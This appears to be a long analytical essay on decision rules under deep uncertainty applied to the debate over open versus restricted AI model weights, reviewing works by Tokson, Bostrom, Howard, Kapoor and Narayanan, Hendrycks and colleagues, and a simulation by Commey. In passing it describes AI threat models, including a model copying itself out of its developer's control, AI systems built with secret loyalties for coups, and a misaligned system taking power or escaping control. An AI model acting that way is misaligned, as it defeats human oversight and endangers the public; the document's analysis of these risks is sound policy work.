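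### Why settle for good enough

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a robust policy should be one that is often acceptable instead of often best. In 1966 the management scientist Martin Starr proposed choosing the option with the highest expected value under the largest number of possible probability assignments. If every pair of p and q counts equally, open release is best for about 69% of pairs and restricted access for about 31%. Staged access passes for every pair at a mark of 30, but it is best for less than 0.2% of pairs, all with a chance of calm below one in eight.

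The usual defence of satisficing comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people searching through options one at a time should stop when they find one that is good enough, because further search takes time and resources. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that this doesn't explain why someone comparing several already known policies should pass over the best. They draw a better argument from voting theory. Starr's rule resembles an ordinary election in which each voter picks one candidate, and robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which each voter can support every acceptable candidate.

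In their example, 60% of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone. If the ballot offers two slightly different combinations, the 60% may split evenly between them, and the tax wins with 40%. Approval voting avoids this because voters can support both combinations. The same could happen with AI release under Starr's rule. If the menu listed three nearly identical open licences, each might be best for about 23% of the pairs, and restricted access would win with 31%. Since any policy can be divided into any number of versions, this is a strong reason to prefer approval voting to Starr's rule.

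Approval voting has this advantage only if the pass mark stays the same when options are added or removed. RAND's analysts usually define success as low regret, which depends on the best available option. If officials accept regret of up to 70 in the original choice between open release and restricted access, both options pass in all three states. Adding the state-enforced ban discussed earlier raises the regret of open release under misuse to 90, so open release fails in that state and restricted access wins. RAND's analysts defend regret by arguing that leaders want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, especially for catastrophes. Runaway warming that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if no available policy could have prevented it.

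Another objection is that satisficing may permit an option that is worse than another in every future, provided both are good enough. The simplest answer is to discard dominated options after applying the pass mark. A harder problem is that approval voting may not be the best voting method, and others need no pass mark. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this the strongest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing. They also note that the method is too new to have much of a track record on long-term decisions. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, writes that its effectiveness still needs more extensive evaluation.

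### What researchers have modelled for AI

Most work that applies these methods to AI governance consists of proposals. Reddel's two-part series *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty* introduces the methods to AI governance researchers and explains how they could use simulations to pursue several goals at once. Reddel suggests an agent-based model, which simulates how separate actors, such as developers, regulators and users, respond to one another. Researchers would use it to test packages of policies across tens of thousands of scenarios. This would help in the open-weights dispute because they could report deaths and loss of political freedom separately instead of combining them into one payoff. Officials would still have to decide how much of one to accept to avoid the other.

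In the June 2026 LessWrong post *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, Drescher proposes free software or a consultancy that would help think tanks test their plans against thousands of possible political and technological shocks. The plans would include signposts, which are events that prompt an organisation to change course. Drescher warns that governments and companies may keep the relevant information secret until it is too late to prepare. If several think tanks relied on the same model, they might also make the same mistakes. Drescher knew of nobody doing this kind of modelling for AI governance.

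Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends this kind of stress-testing for AI companies' safety policies. People who can't agree on the probability of a disaster may still be willing to disclose what they would do if it happened. Mengesha therefore proposes a public registry of scenarios, in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their planned responses. A company could lose a bond if it failed to act as promised. The paper runs no simulation. Its examples of neglected scenarios include criminal use of AI agents and a model that copies itself out of its developer's control, but not abuse of power by a developer or government.

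The closest published simulation is in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). It compares four release policies: controlled access, a period of access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Its central idea is that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get something similar. A foreign intelligence service may steal the weights or use a rival model, while a small hospital's security team has to wait. Restriction can still be the better policy if it stops enough of the less capable attackers who would use a public model.

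Commey's second policy is a form of staged access, and the paper gives a formula for the chance that it provides a real head start. Let μ be the yearly rate at which selected defenders put protection in place, λ the yearly rate at which sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute, and τ the number of years before public release. The chance that a representative defender is ready before both the attackers and the release is

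[μ / (μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

In Commey's baseline, defenders take about five months on average and attackers about 13 months, and a window of 1.72 years succeeds about 72% of the time. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely barely helps. Using these speeds to set the misuse payoff of staged access is much better than guessing between 35 and 5, because researchers could in principle measure both speeds.

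Commey ran the four policies through 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first period in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrow and 32.3% when they were wide. Commey says the shares are not probabilities. They also count how often each policy is best, as Starr's rule does, so they don't show how often each would be acceptable. Three of the four policies end with public weights, so the shares also depend partly on how the set of policies was drawn up.

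The simulation gives misuse its own inputs but includes abuse by those in control only as part of broader costs. When opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations, and this rises to 38.2% in the highest quarter. One of the broader costs combines political capture with security breaches and service failures, and Commey sets it to zero in the baseline. As that cost rises from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest, the share of combinations in which controlled access is best falls from 25.8% to 12.7%. The size of that drop suggests that abuse should be modelled in more detail. Commey's simulation has no actor who tries to seize power and does not represent how open weights might stop one.

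No published simulation appears to model both misuse and abuse by controllers directly. Such a study would need several measurements that Commey lists as missing, including how long attackers and defenders take to obtain an adequate substitute, how quickly defenders turn access into working protection, how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how often providers' safeguards block legitimate defensive work. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. But the gap between release dates doesn't show how long a particular attacker needs to get a usable model.

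The study would also need inputs on the abuse of power that Commey's list doesn't cover. Researchers would have to estimate how large a lead in AI a company or government needs before others can no longer restrain it, how long it takes to turn that lead into political control, and whether courts, employees or rival companies could intervene in time. They would also have to estimate how much open weights help the would-be ruler and how much they help the people resisting, who may lack the computing power to run the best models. The study would need to link the two dangers as well. A thief who steals a restricted model creates a misuse risk that defenders without access can't easily answer, and a serious attack may give a government a reason to take more control. Precedents could suggest ranges for some of these inputs, but experts who disagree about open weights would probably choose different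 ranges. The study would be useful for describing the conditions under which each policy fails, which both sides could then check against evidence.

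## Worst-case and precautionary arguments in the published debate

Without a simulation of both AI misuse and concentrated power, most people who argue about access to AI reason from the outcome they fear most. Tokson names his decision rule, maximin. Most other writers don't name one, so readers have to infer the premises from essays meant to persuade.

### Tokson's maximin case for regulation

In his reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Tokson points out that policymakers already act on pandemics, climate change and genetic modification, although experts can only estimate those risks. In reconstructed form, his argument for treating AI in the same way is:

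1. Advanced AI carries a meaningful risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify precisely.
2. In such cases, policymakers should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.
3. The worst outcome of regulating AI is less bad than the worst outcome of leaving it alone.
4. Policymakers should therefore regulate AI now, without waiting for better estimates.

Tokson says most of this in similar words, but he never states the comparison of worst outcomes in step 3, which the argument depends on. He says only that regulation makes sense if it reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk. The comparison is easy to accept for SB 1047, a California bill that he called a small step in the right direction, because basic safety requirements for AI developers are unlikely to end in tyranny. It is much harder to accept for a law that lets only a few licensed companies hold powerful models. Tokson doesn't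 mention concentrated power, so he gives no reason to think that the worst outcome of such a law would be better than that of open release.

Maximin also doesn't support his conclusion by itself. Regulation may make extinction less likely, but if extinction is still possible, both policies have the same worst outcome and maximin ranks them equally. An official who wants to count the reduced risk in regulation's favor has to use probabilities. She could use Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which compares policies by their lowest expected value over a range of probabilities, but she would then also need a range for the abuse of power.

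Tokson himself relies on probabilities. He cites a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more, though the median expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament said 3%. If 10% is roughly right, expected value also supports burdensome precautions, and maximin adds little. He concedes that regulation might be a mistake if policymakers estimate that the benefits it blocks outweigh the harms it prevents, a comparison that nobody following maximin strictly would make. His position is closer to cost-benefit analysis with rough numbers and a strong aversion to catastrophe. That is easier to defend than strict maximin, but it requires him to count the dangers of regulation too.

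### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) makes a more general argument for control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. The secret would then have come out even if governments had closed every physics department, and extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

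His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and coordinating states. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The part that concerns individuals and small groups can be reconstructed as follows:

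1. Some future technology may let one person or a small group cause mass destruction with materials that anyone can get.
2. A few people would use it even if they were certain to be caught.
3. Only policing that intercepts nearly every attempt could then prevent devastation.
4. Governments might have only days or hours between the discovery and the first attack, too little time to build such a system.
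5. There is therefore a reason to build it in advance.

The crucial premise is that nothing milder than near-perfect policing would work. Bostrom argues that censorship fails because other people rediscover the idea, and that deterrence fails against people who don't care what happens to them. Modestly reducing the number of such people would also help little. Suppose devastation would take somewhere between one and 10,000 attackers, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers would then cover only about 0.3 of the four factors of ten, or 7.5% of the range. (Bostrom estimates that it might cut the risk by 5% or 10%.) Cutting the number by a factor of 1,000 would cover three-quarters of the range. This reasoning favours severe measures over moderate ones.

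Bostrom's severe example is the "High-tech Panopticon." Everybody would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI systems would classify what the wearer is doing, and officers would watch anything suspicious and could send a drone or the police. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output.

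He is writing about technology in general, and AI appears mostly as a tool of surveillance. The hypothesis applies to open weights only if a published model could be the black ball or could help someone find it. One of his milder proposals applies more directly because it restricts access. He suggests that a few closely monitored providers could offer DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine.

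### The danger in Bostrom's remedy

Bostrom acknowledges that a state able to stop nearly every act of mass destruction can also stop nearly every act of resistance. Better social control could protect despots from rebellion, and if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He accepts that building a system of control in advance and leaving it on standby still creates a risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intends to turn it on.

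He offers two partial answers. Engineers might design the system so that several independent parties must approve its use and each sees only the information it needs. A careful project in calm times might also pre-empt a more dangerous one that a frightened government would rush through after an attack. He thinks an overall increase in the risk of totalitarianism might still be worth accepting. But he says little about the downsides, because he considers them well known, and gives no verdict on whether the world should build such a system.

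Critics sometimes overstate Bostrom's case for surveillance. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presented his plan as a "one-size-fits-all antidote". A commenter objected that Bostrom discusses the dangers of surveillance and global governance and would agree that they are enormous. The commenter is right about the text. Bostrom claims only that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason in favour of surveillance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. His argument therefore depends on probabilities and has little to do with maximin. Concluding that governments should build the system requires the further premise that the danger of devastation outweighs the danger of permanent tyranny.

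Maximin wouldn't necessarily help them. The state-enforced ban in the earlier example resembles Bostrom's remedy but is milder, and its worst payoff is lower than that of restricted access and no better than that of open release.

### Howard's case against restriction

In July 2023 the AI researcher Jeremy Howard replied to a white paper, partly by people connected to OpenAI and Google, that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for the most capable models. The white paper argued that uncertainty about the best regulatory approach should not impede immediate action, which closely resembles the wording of the Rio declaration. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, answers that perhaps it should. He asks regulators to follow the medical principle of doing no harm, because the effects of a bad rule may be impossible to undo. In other words, he applies precaution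 to the regulation. His argument has roughly these steps, although he doesn't number them:

1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, so a law that demands safe models will confine the public to narrow services built on top of them.
2. If AI becomes enormously powerful, people with full access to the models will have far more power than everyone else.
3. People who crave power will get full access anyway, by training their own models, stealing the weights, or taking over the organisations that hold them.
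4. Society is safer from those people if everyone has full access than if only a few do.
5. Governments should therefore regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone.

It might seem inconsistent to say both that restrictions will leak and that they will concentrate power. Howard's answer is that leaks go to the wrong people. Companies, governments and criminals end up with the models, while law-abiding people have to make do with the limited services. (Commey's simulation includes a similar effect.)

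Howard also divides the future into two cases. If AI never becomes able to destroy society, licensing is unnecessary and might let established companies capture the regulator, which he thinks people could live with. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing puts it in the hands of a few. On this account licensing is worse in both cases, so openness would dominate and no probabilities would be needed, but only if the second case contains a single danger. Technology powerful enough to make its owners more powerful than any state may also be powerful enough to let a small group of attackers kill millions. Openness no longer dominates once abuse by owners and misuse by attackers are treated as separate cases.

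The conclusion therefore depends on step 4, the claim that universal access makes people safer. Howard supports it with the record of open-source software and the observation that most people are not "Bad Guys" and would use AI to create and protect. He adds that an AI system able to exploit weak infrastructure could also identify what needs protection. If benchtop DNA printers could produce a dangerous pathogen, he argues, securing them all would be a big job, but smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers. That is a good point about the long run, but it doesn't show that the printers would be secure before the first attacker used one. Having mostly well-meaning users also offers little protection when one malicious user is enough to cause the harm.

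Howard also supports his argument with a forecast, writing that "we have time" and citing an analysis that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. That forecast is now more than three years old. It also fits poorly with the rest of the essay, because the warning about concentrated power applies only if AI becomes very powerful.

Howard thinks that effective control over AI development would require surveillance of all the world's computers, because volunteers could pool ordinary gaming hardware to train a model. Bostrom arrives at a similar regime from the opposite starting point. Both expect weaker measures to fail, and they differ mainly over whether such surveillance would be worse than the threat. Howard had already taken a side on that question in May 2023. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an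 Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks of technology have historically come from the people who control it.

### How a few people could seize power

Howard says little about how a company with the best model would come to rule others. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give more detail in *AI-enabled coups*. Coups have always needed many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. Advanced AI could remove that obstacle in three ways. Political or military leaders could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that later run government departments or military robots. A few insiders could have exclusive access to AI with superhuman skills in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

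These routes make the worst outcome of restricted access more credible, and they don't require the plotters to be unusual people. The report recommends that AI developers set and enforce rules against helping with coups, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several separate parties. It also recommends that governments oversee the leading projects, set principles for their own use of AI, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. It does not recommend open weights as the remedy.

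All of this is compatible with keeping the weights private, because access stays restricted while more people control it and watch one another. Open weights would help against insiders with exclusive access, at least while the published models are as good as the private ones. They would help much less against a president who commands an automated army, because citizens who can download a model still don't have the robots. So someone can accept Howard's worst case in full and still reject his remedy of open weights.

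### Kapoor and Narayanan's test for extraordinary interventions

Kapoor and Narayanan are more worried about governments. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary measures such as stopping companies from releasing some products. They propose three signs that an intervention is extraordinary:

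- It restricts activity because of anticipated harm, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal democratic procedures, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

An intervention can count as extraordinary without having all three features, and the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. It is also more extraordinary if a less restrictive alternative would work. An executive order banning open weights because terrorists might use them would have all three. The same ban passed by a legislature would have two, and a law that punishes someone for using a model in an attack would have none.

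In the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan support the test with historical examples. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. It later dropped those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI controls to escalate in the same way. Because rivals can match the best models within months, a government that wants to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to extend its controls from open weights to other forms of access, and then require licences for new models. They ask anyone who proposes such controls to say where they would stop.

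This is partly a rival precautionary principle. In terms of Steel's tripod, the harm is a permanent expansion of state power, the evidence is a set of precedents, and the recommended precaution is a higher standard of justification for the state. Because this harm is itself anticipated, Kapoor and Narayanan can't object to precaution as such, and they say it is sometimes warranted. *AI as Normal Technology* had already applied similar reasoning to policy errors, warning that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

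The rest of the test is about legitimacy and doesn't depend on whether the feared escalation happens. Many people would think a government owes them an explanation if it restricts a thousand innocent developers to stop one criminal, or avoids a vote it might lose. But the test applies only to governments, so it doesn't cover a company that withholds its model and uses it to gain unaccountable power.

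### Harms that allow no second attempt

The test also leaves out how bad the harm would be. A ban that might prevent a few thousand cases of fraud gets the same score as one that might prevent a pandemic. Someone can consider severity later, when deciding whether the justification is strong enough, but the test gives no guidance on how much it should count.

Safety advocates object to waiting for demonstrated harm, because the first demonstration could be a catastrophe, such as someone using a model to help release an engineered virus that kills a billion people. Bostrom's argument about short warning times is a version of this objection. Tokson similarly warns that a cautious, government-sceptical approach could delay restrictions until it is far too late.

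The reply is strongest against people who would deal with harm after it happens. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) starts from nearly the same premise as Tokson, that nobody can know the outcomes in advance, and concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns. She therefore prefers rules for specific uses, with insurance and other forms of redress. Redress works for a faulty medical chatbot, but it can't work for extinction and probably can't for a disaster large enough to bankrupt the insurers.

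This argument is weaker against Kapoor and Narayanan, who also want to act in advance, by screening orders for synthetic DNA and strengthening the defences of hospitals and power grids, but without restricting models. Their evidence comes mostly from computer security, where 15-year-olds could bring down leading e-commerce sites in the early days of the internet, before defenders caught up. But people could recover from those harms. No civilisation has suffered an unrecoverable disaster and then improved its defences, so the historical record will always make learning from mistakes look safer than it is.

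Supporters also sometimes overstate what the reply proves. It shows that officials may have to act before the harm occurs, but not that restricting access would prevent it. The same reasoning also applies to permanent tyranny, which would leave no second chance either.

### Two versions of the same argument

| Author | Worst case | Cost of the proposed remedy | Who has to justify their position |
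|---|---|---|---|
| Tokson | Extinction from AI | Lost innovation; no mention of concentrated power | People who want to wait |
| Bostrom | Mass destruction by a few people | Possible totalitarianism, listed but not weighed | Left open |
| Howard | Rule by those with full access | Some bad actors, whom everyone else can counter | People who want to regulate |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Ever-growing state control | Large investment, but far less burdensome than restriction | People who want to restrict |

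Tokson and Howard each start from one terrible outcome and pay much less attention to what their remedy could cause. Sunstein criticised this habit of looking at one threat at a time. Much of Tokson's argument would match Howard's if the dangers were swapped. Both say that the danger is uncertain, that it could be irreversible, and that the other side must not risk it.

Some of these authors are more one-sided than others. Bostrom names the danger in his remedy and declines to give a verdict. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that the American government has done poorly at the kind of work their remedy requires. Tokson and Howard say the least about the danger on the other side and draw the firmest conclusions.

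Arguments over the burden of proof are hard to settle because neither side can prove safety. One response is to make the people with the most information disclose it. Transparency laws do this by requiring developers to publish their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company supported such laws first because rules written too early might miss the real risks, and more targeted laws could follow once the evidence was clearer. Disclosure burdens developers much less than a ban and could also expose some abuses of power, but it helps only with dangers that give some warning before they cause the most harm.

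### Where the two worst cases differ

A worst-case argument clearly favours restriction if misuse could end humanity and abuse could lead only to a few decades of dictatorship, because extinction is permanent and people have overthrown many tyrannies. But both assumptions may be wrong. Killing 15% of the world's population, Bostrom's threshold, would be the worst disaster in history, yet the other 85% could survive and rebuild. Advanced AI might also make tyranny last much longer. A dictatorship with a 2% chance of falling each year lasts 50 years on average. If automated police and soldiers cut that chance to 0.1%, the average rises to 1,000 years. A worst-case argument would favour openness if the worst misuse were a terrible but survivable attack and the worst abuse were a thousand-year dictatorship.

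Much of the extinction risk is also wrongly counted as a risk of misuse. Tokson worries about people losing control of a superhuman AI, which could happen without anyone misusing a published model. A company could build such a system internally, so keeping the weights private does not by itself rule out extinction. Restriction may still help if it slows careless developers down. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *AI-enabled coups* adds that plotters who rely on AI to seize power would have to trust it, and would make it easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself. On that view, an attempted tyranny could also end in extinction.

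The two dangers also come from different people. Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million might want to cause mass destruction regardless of the consequences. At that rate, ten million people able to run an open model would include at least ten who want this. If only 1,000 people have unrestricted access to a private model, probably none of them does. But far more people want power than want to destroy the world, and Howard expects ambitious people to seek jobs at the organisations that control the best models. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could do harm, but makes those who still have access more likely to want power.

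Finally, the two dangers develop at different speeds. An engineered virus could spread around the world before a government had agreed on a response, so most of the useful work has to happen before the attack. A company that gains influence through market share and lobbying might take years to become dangerous, which gives courts, voters and rivals time to intervene. This difference is the best reason to treat the two worst cases differently, because a government could restrict a model now and loosen the restriction if the developer became too powerful. The argument doesn't cover a sudden coup by insiders, whose preparations might be visible only within the company. Slow harm can also persist because it is profitable. Howard cites leaded petrol, which makers kept selling for decades although its inventor had suffered from lead poisoning. Companies that profit from a gradual concentration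 of power can use the extra time to make action against them harder.

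## Regret, reversibility and robustness in the published debate

Some writers on AI policy worry more about acting on a mistaken view of the future than about one terrible outcome. They look for policies that hold up if that view is wrong, or that a government can change once it learns more. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, is the fullest attempt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, while people stay in control of it. Many safety advocates instead expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything and may escape their control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that either evidence or compromise will settle this disagreement.

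They therefore ask policymakers to prefer policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if their underlying assumptions turn out to be false. This resembles robust satisficing, with the requirement that a policy do at least as well as not adopting it, whichever camp is right.

### "No regret" measures and open releases

Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals for resilience into four groups:

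- **Protecting democracy in general:** support for a free press, fair labour markets and other institutions that AI might weaken.
- **Building knowledge and skills:** research on AI risks, transparency from developers, technical expertise in government and international cooperation.
- **Preparing for AI incidents:** early warning systems, defences against known risks, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.
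- **Spreading power:** competition (including open model releases), AI that is widely available for defence, and several regulators instead of one.

They call every group except the last "no regret" and hope that both camps can agree on those groups. They leave out the last group because they admit that open models might lead to people losing control of a superintelligent system. Open release therefore fails their own test, but they still recommend it, cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course.

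A government can easily reverse some of these measures. It can merge its regulators, stop promoting competition or forbid further releases. But it can't take back weights that developers have already published, so being ready to change course gives little protection against misuse of those weights.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they only prefer robust policies, rather than require them, and that banning open weights needs a justification while permitting them doesn't. That reply depends on the status quo. In a country where developers may already publish their weights, a government that leaves them alone has adopted no new policy, so there is nothing to test. In a country that requires a licence, abolishing the licence is a new policy, and it fails the robustness test. Yet people in both countries would end up with the same models and the same attackers. A test that compares each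 policy with the status quo can rule out changes, but a government choosing its first rules can't use it to decide which ones to adopt.

### The case against nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, which includes export controls, licences to build powerful AI and bans on open weights. They think governments can't enforce it. Many organisations have shared their code, data and training methods, and states can easily afford to train their own models. Criminals can ignore licences. As training gets cheaper, monitoring the data centres where it happens also becomes less practical.

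They also think that nonproliferation makes society brittle. If everyone relies on a few models, attackers can exploit one flaw in many places, as they did in the 2000s with worms that spread through Microsoft Windows. Only researchers at a few companies can study the best models closely. And a society that relies on restricting models may neglect its other defences, which leaves it exposed if someone leaks the weights or an adversary trains a similar model.

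The enforcement argument is good evidence that restriction won't keep AI from rival states. It is weaker for small groups of terrorists. Restriction may still delay them, as it does in Commey's simulation, although falling costs might shorten that delay.

The argument about neglected defences is an objection to relying on restriction alone. A government could restrict weights and also pay for better hospitals, software and power grids. If the weights then leaked, ordinary defenders would have lost time they could have spent using the model, but the public wouldn't be defenceless. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments would do both, because they regard nonproliferation as a mindset that encourages centralised control. That is a prediction about politics, and it would be wrong for a government that kept doing both.

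On biological weapons, they argue that dangerous information is already online, and that defences against existing bioterrorism, such as controls on materials and equipment, will also work against terrorists who use AI. This is persuasive if AI only repeats what a determined person could look up, but less so if it can explain to a beginner why an experiment failed, because the controls would then have to stop more attackers, and more competent ones.

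### A rival plan that claims to be robust

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also describe their plan as robust, but nonproliferation is one of its three parts, alongside competitiveness and deterrence. They use "deterrence" to mean that if one state tries to dominate the world with AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, for example by corrupting its training runs or, as a last resort, attacking its data centres.

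"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a hands-off approach because terrorists would get dangerous models, a voluntary moratorium because nobody could verify it, and a single government project because it would provoke rivals. Its table comparing low, medium and high control recommends medium control throughout. For model weights that people could turn into weapons, low control would give everyone access, high control would give one state a monopoly, and medium control would limit access to several responsible states.

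The two works reach different conclusions partly because they test their plans against different futures.

| Future | Narayanan and Kapoor | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI spreads slowly and people stay in control | Their main expectation | Not one of the threats they plan for |
| Terrorists use AI to make a virus | Strengthen existing defences | Keep dangerous weights private and check users |
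| A superintelligent system escapes control | Speculative, but open releases could make it worse | Rivals sabotage reckless projects |
| One state uses AI to dominate others by force | Military AI is outside the essay's scope | Rivals sabotage the project |
| A company or government uses AI to dominate its own people | Competition, open models and stronger democratic institutions | A brief proposal to share computing power |

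Hendrycks and colleagues take concentrated power seriously when one state might rule the others, and they warn that AI surveillance could sustain an unshakable totalitarian regime, but the protection they propose against domination at home is much weaker. They suggest giving every citizen a key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that citizen could use or rent out. The keys would give citizens some bargaining power, but a government that already controlled the data centres could refuse to honour them. Sabotage by foreign rivals wouldn't help much either, because a ruler can oppress citizens with AI that is too weak to threaten another superpower.

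Their nonproliferation policy avoids some of the brittleness that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. They want companies to protect model weights from terrorists and disloyal employees, but think it implausible to keep the weights from the most capable foreign intelligence services, so their plan doesn't fail if a superpower steals a model. They also recommend several layers of protection, such as tracking AI chips, checking users' identities and filtering dangerous requests, because any one layer may fail.

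They say that releasing model weights can advance safety research, and they call for a cost-benefit analysis of each release. But they propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist, since nobody could undo the release. If AI never becomes that capable, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the ban never applies, so it would sacrifice far fewer of the benefits of open weights than a general ban would.

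How many models the ban covers depends on how officials measure expertise. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some leading systems without safeguards already beat experts on many virology benchmarks. The ban could soon cover most of the best open models if a benchmark score is enough, but it might cover none for years if officials have to show that a beginner could make a dangerous virus in a real laboratory.

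The two works also disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Narayanan and Kapoor think automated searches for software flaws tend to favour defenders, who can check their own systems first. They cite Google's use of language models to find flaws in open-source software. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that operators of power grids and water systems may leave known flaws unrepaired for years because they can't shut the equipment down. They add that in biology, an attacker can release a virus long before anyone has a cure. Both accounts can be true, since a web browser gets updates far more often than a water plant. Together, the accounts support different policies for different capabilities, but a general-purpose model may have all of them.

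### Regret arguments for each side

Neither side appears to have published an explicit minimax-regret argument about open weights, though researchers have made such arguments on other subjects. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) builds 100 economic models of climate change from published parts, derives candidate policies from them, and ranks the policies by their largest regret. It averages over uncertain numbers within each model but assigns no probabilities to the models themselves. In a paper on superintelligence, Dominitz and Manski recommend minimax regret for prediction problems, but they don't apply it to releasing weights.

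The following arguments are reconstructions. Their premises come mostly from *AI as Normal Technology* and *Superintelligence Strategy*, but neither work presents them in this form.

**Reconstruction for open release**

1. If powerful people try to abuse AI, a society that restricted access will badly miss the competition and independent expertise that open models would have given it.
2. If attackers try to misuse AI, many will get a capable model even under restriction, so restriction would have prevented little of the harm.
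3. Open release therefore has the smaller largest regret.

**Reconstruction for restricted access**

1. If attackers can use a published model to start a pandemic, the developer will have caused an enormous loss that it could have avoided.
2. If nobody attempts serious harm, restriction costs only part of the benefits, because vetted researchers can still use the model and the developer can publish it later.
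3. If powerful people try to abuse AI, rival states and domestic laws can restrain them almost as well as open weights could.
4. Restricted access therefore has the smaller largest regret.

Each argument changes one payoff in the original worked example, where the largest regret was 60 for open release and 70 for restricted access. The argument for openness lowers the score of restricted access under misuse. If that score falls from 60 to 20, the largest regret of open release drops to 20. The argument for restriction raises the score of restricted access under abuse. If that score rises from 10 to 60, the largest regret of restricted access drops to 30. The dispute is then about how well restriction stops attackers, which researchers could study, and how much protection it leaves against those in control, which is much harder to test.

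### Preparing to regulate later

Another approach is to postpone the decision while improving the government's ability to make it. The legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026) make the main proposal of this kind in *Radical Optionality*. They would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the capacity to regulate. Governments would hire experts, test models, protect whistleblowers and require developers to report on their safety work. Winter and Bullock think this has to start early because recruiting specialists and setting up secure ways to share information takes years.

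Winter and Bullock illustrate the danger of premature rules with SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on top of another whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock prefer definitions that an agency can update and rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs.

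Their case for spending so much still uses expected value. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would be worthwhile if it had a 5% chance of improving the transition to advanced AI. This argument doesn't require a precise probability, and the cost is mostly public money, so the argument is less controversial than using a rough guess to justify a ban.

The plan is harder to apply to model weights. Winter and Bullock want developers to guard their weights against theft, because once a foreign power has a copy, the government can no longer control how anyone uses the model. Publishing the weights has the same effect on a larger scale. If the government avoids regulation and a developer publishes, the government can still restrict later models but not that one. Winter and Bullock take no position on whether developers should be free to publish in the meantime.

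Open-access advocates have reason to fear even a temporary restriction, because regulations tend to persist. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a bad federal law may be very hard to repeal. This strengthens the case for restrictions that lapse unless renewed.

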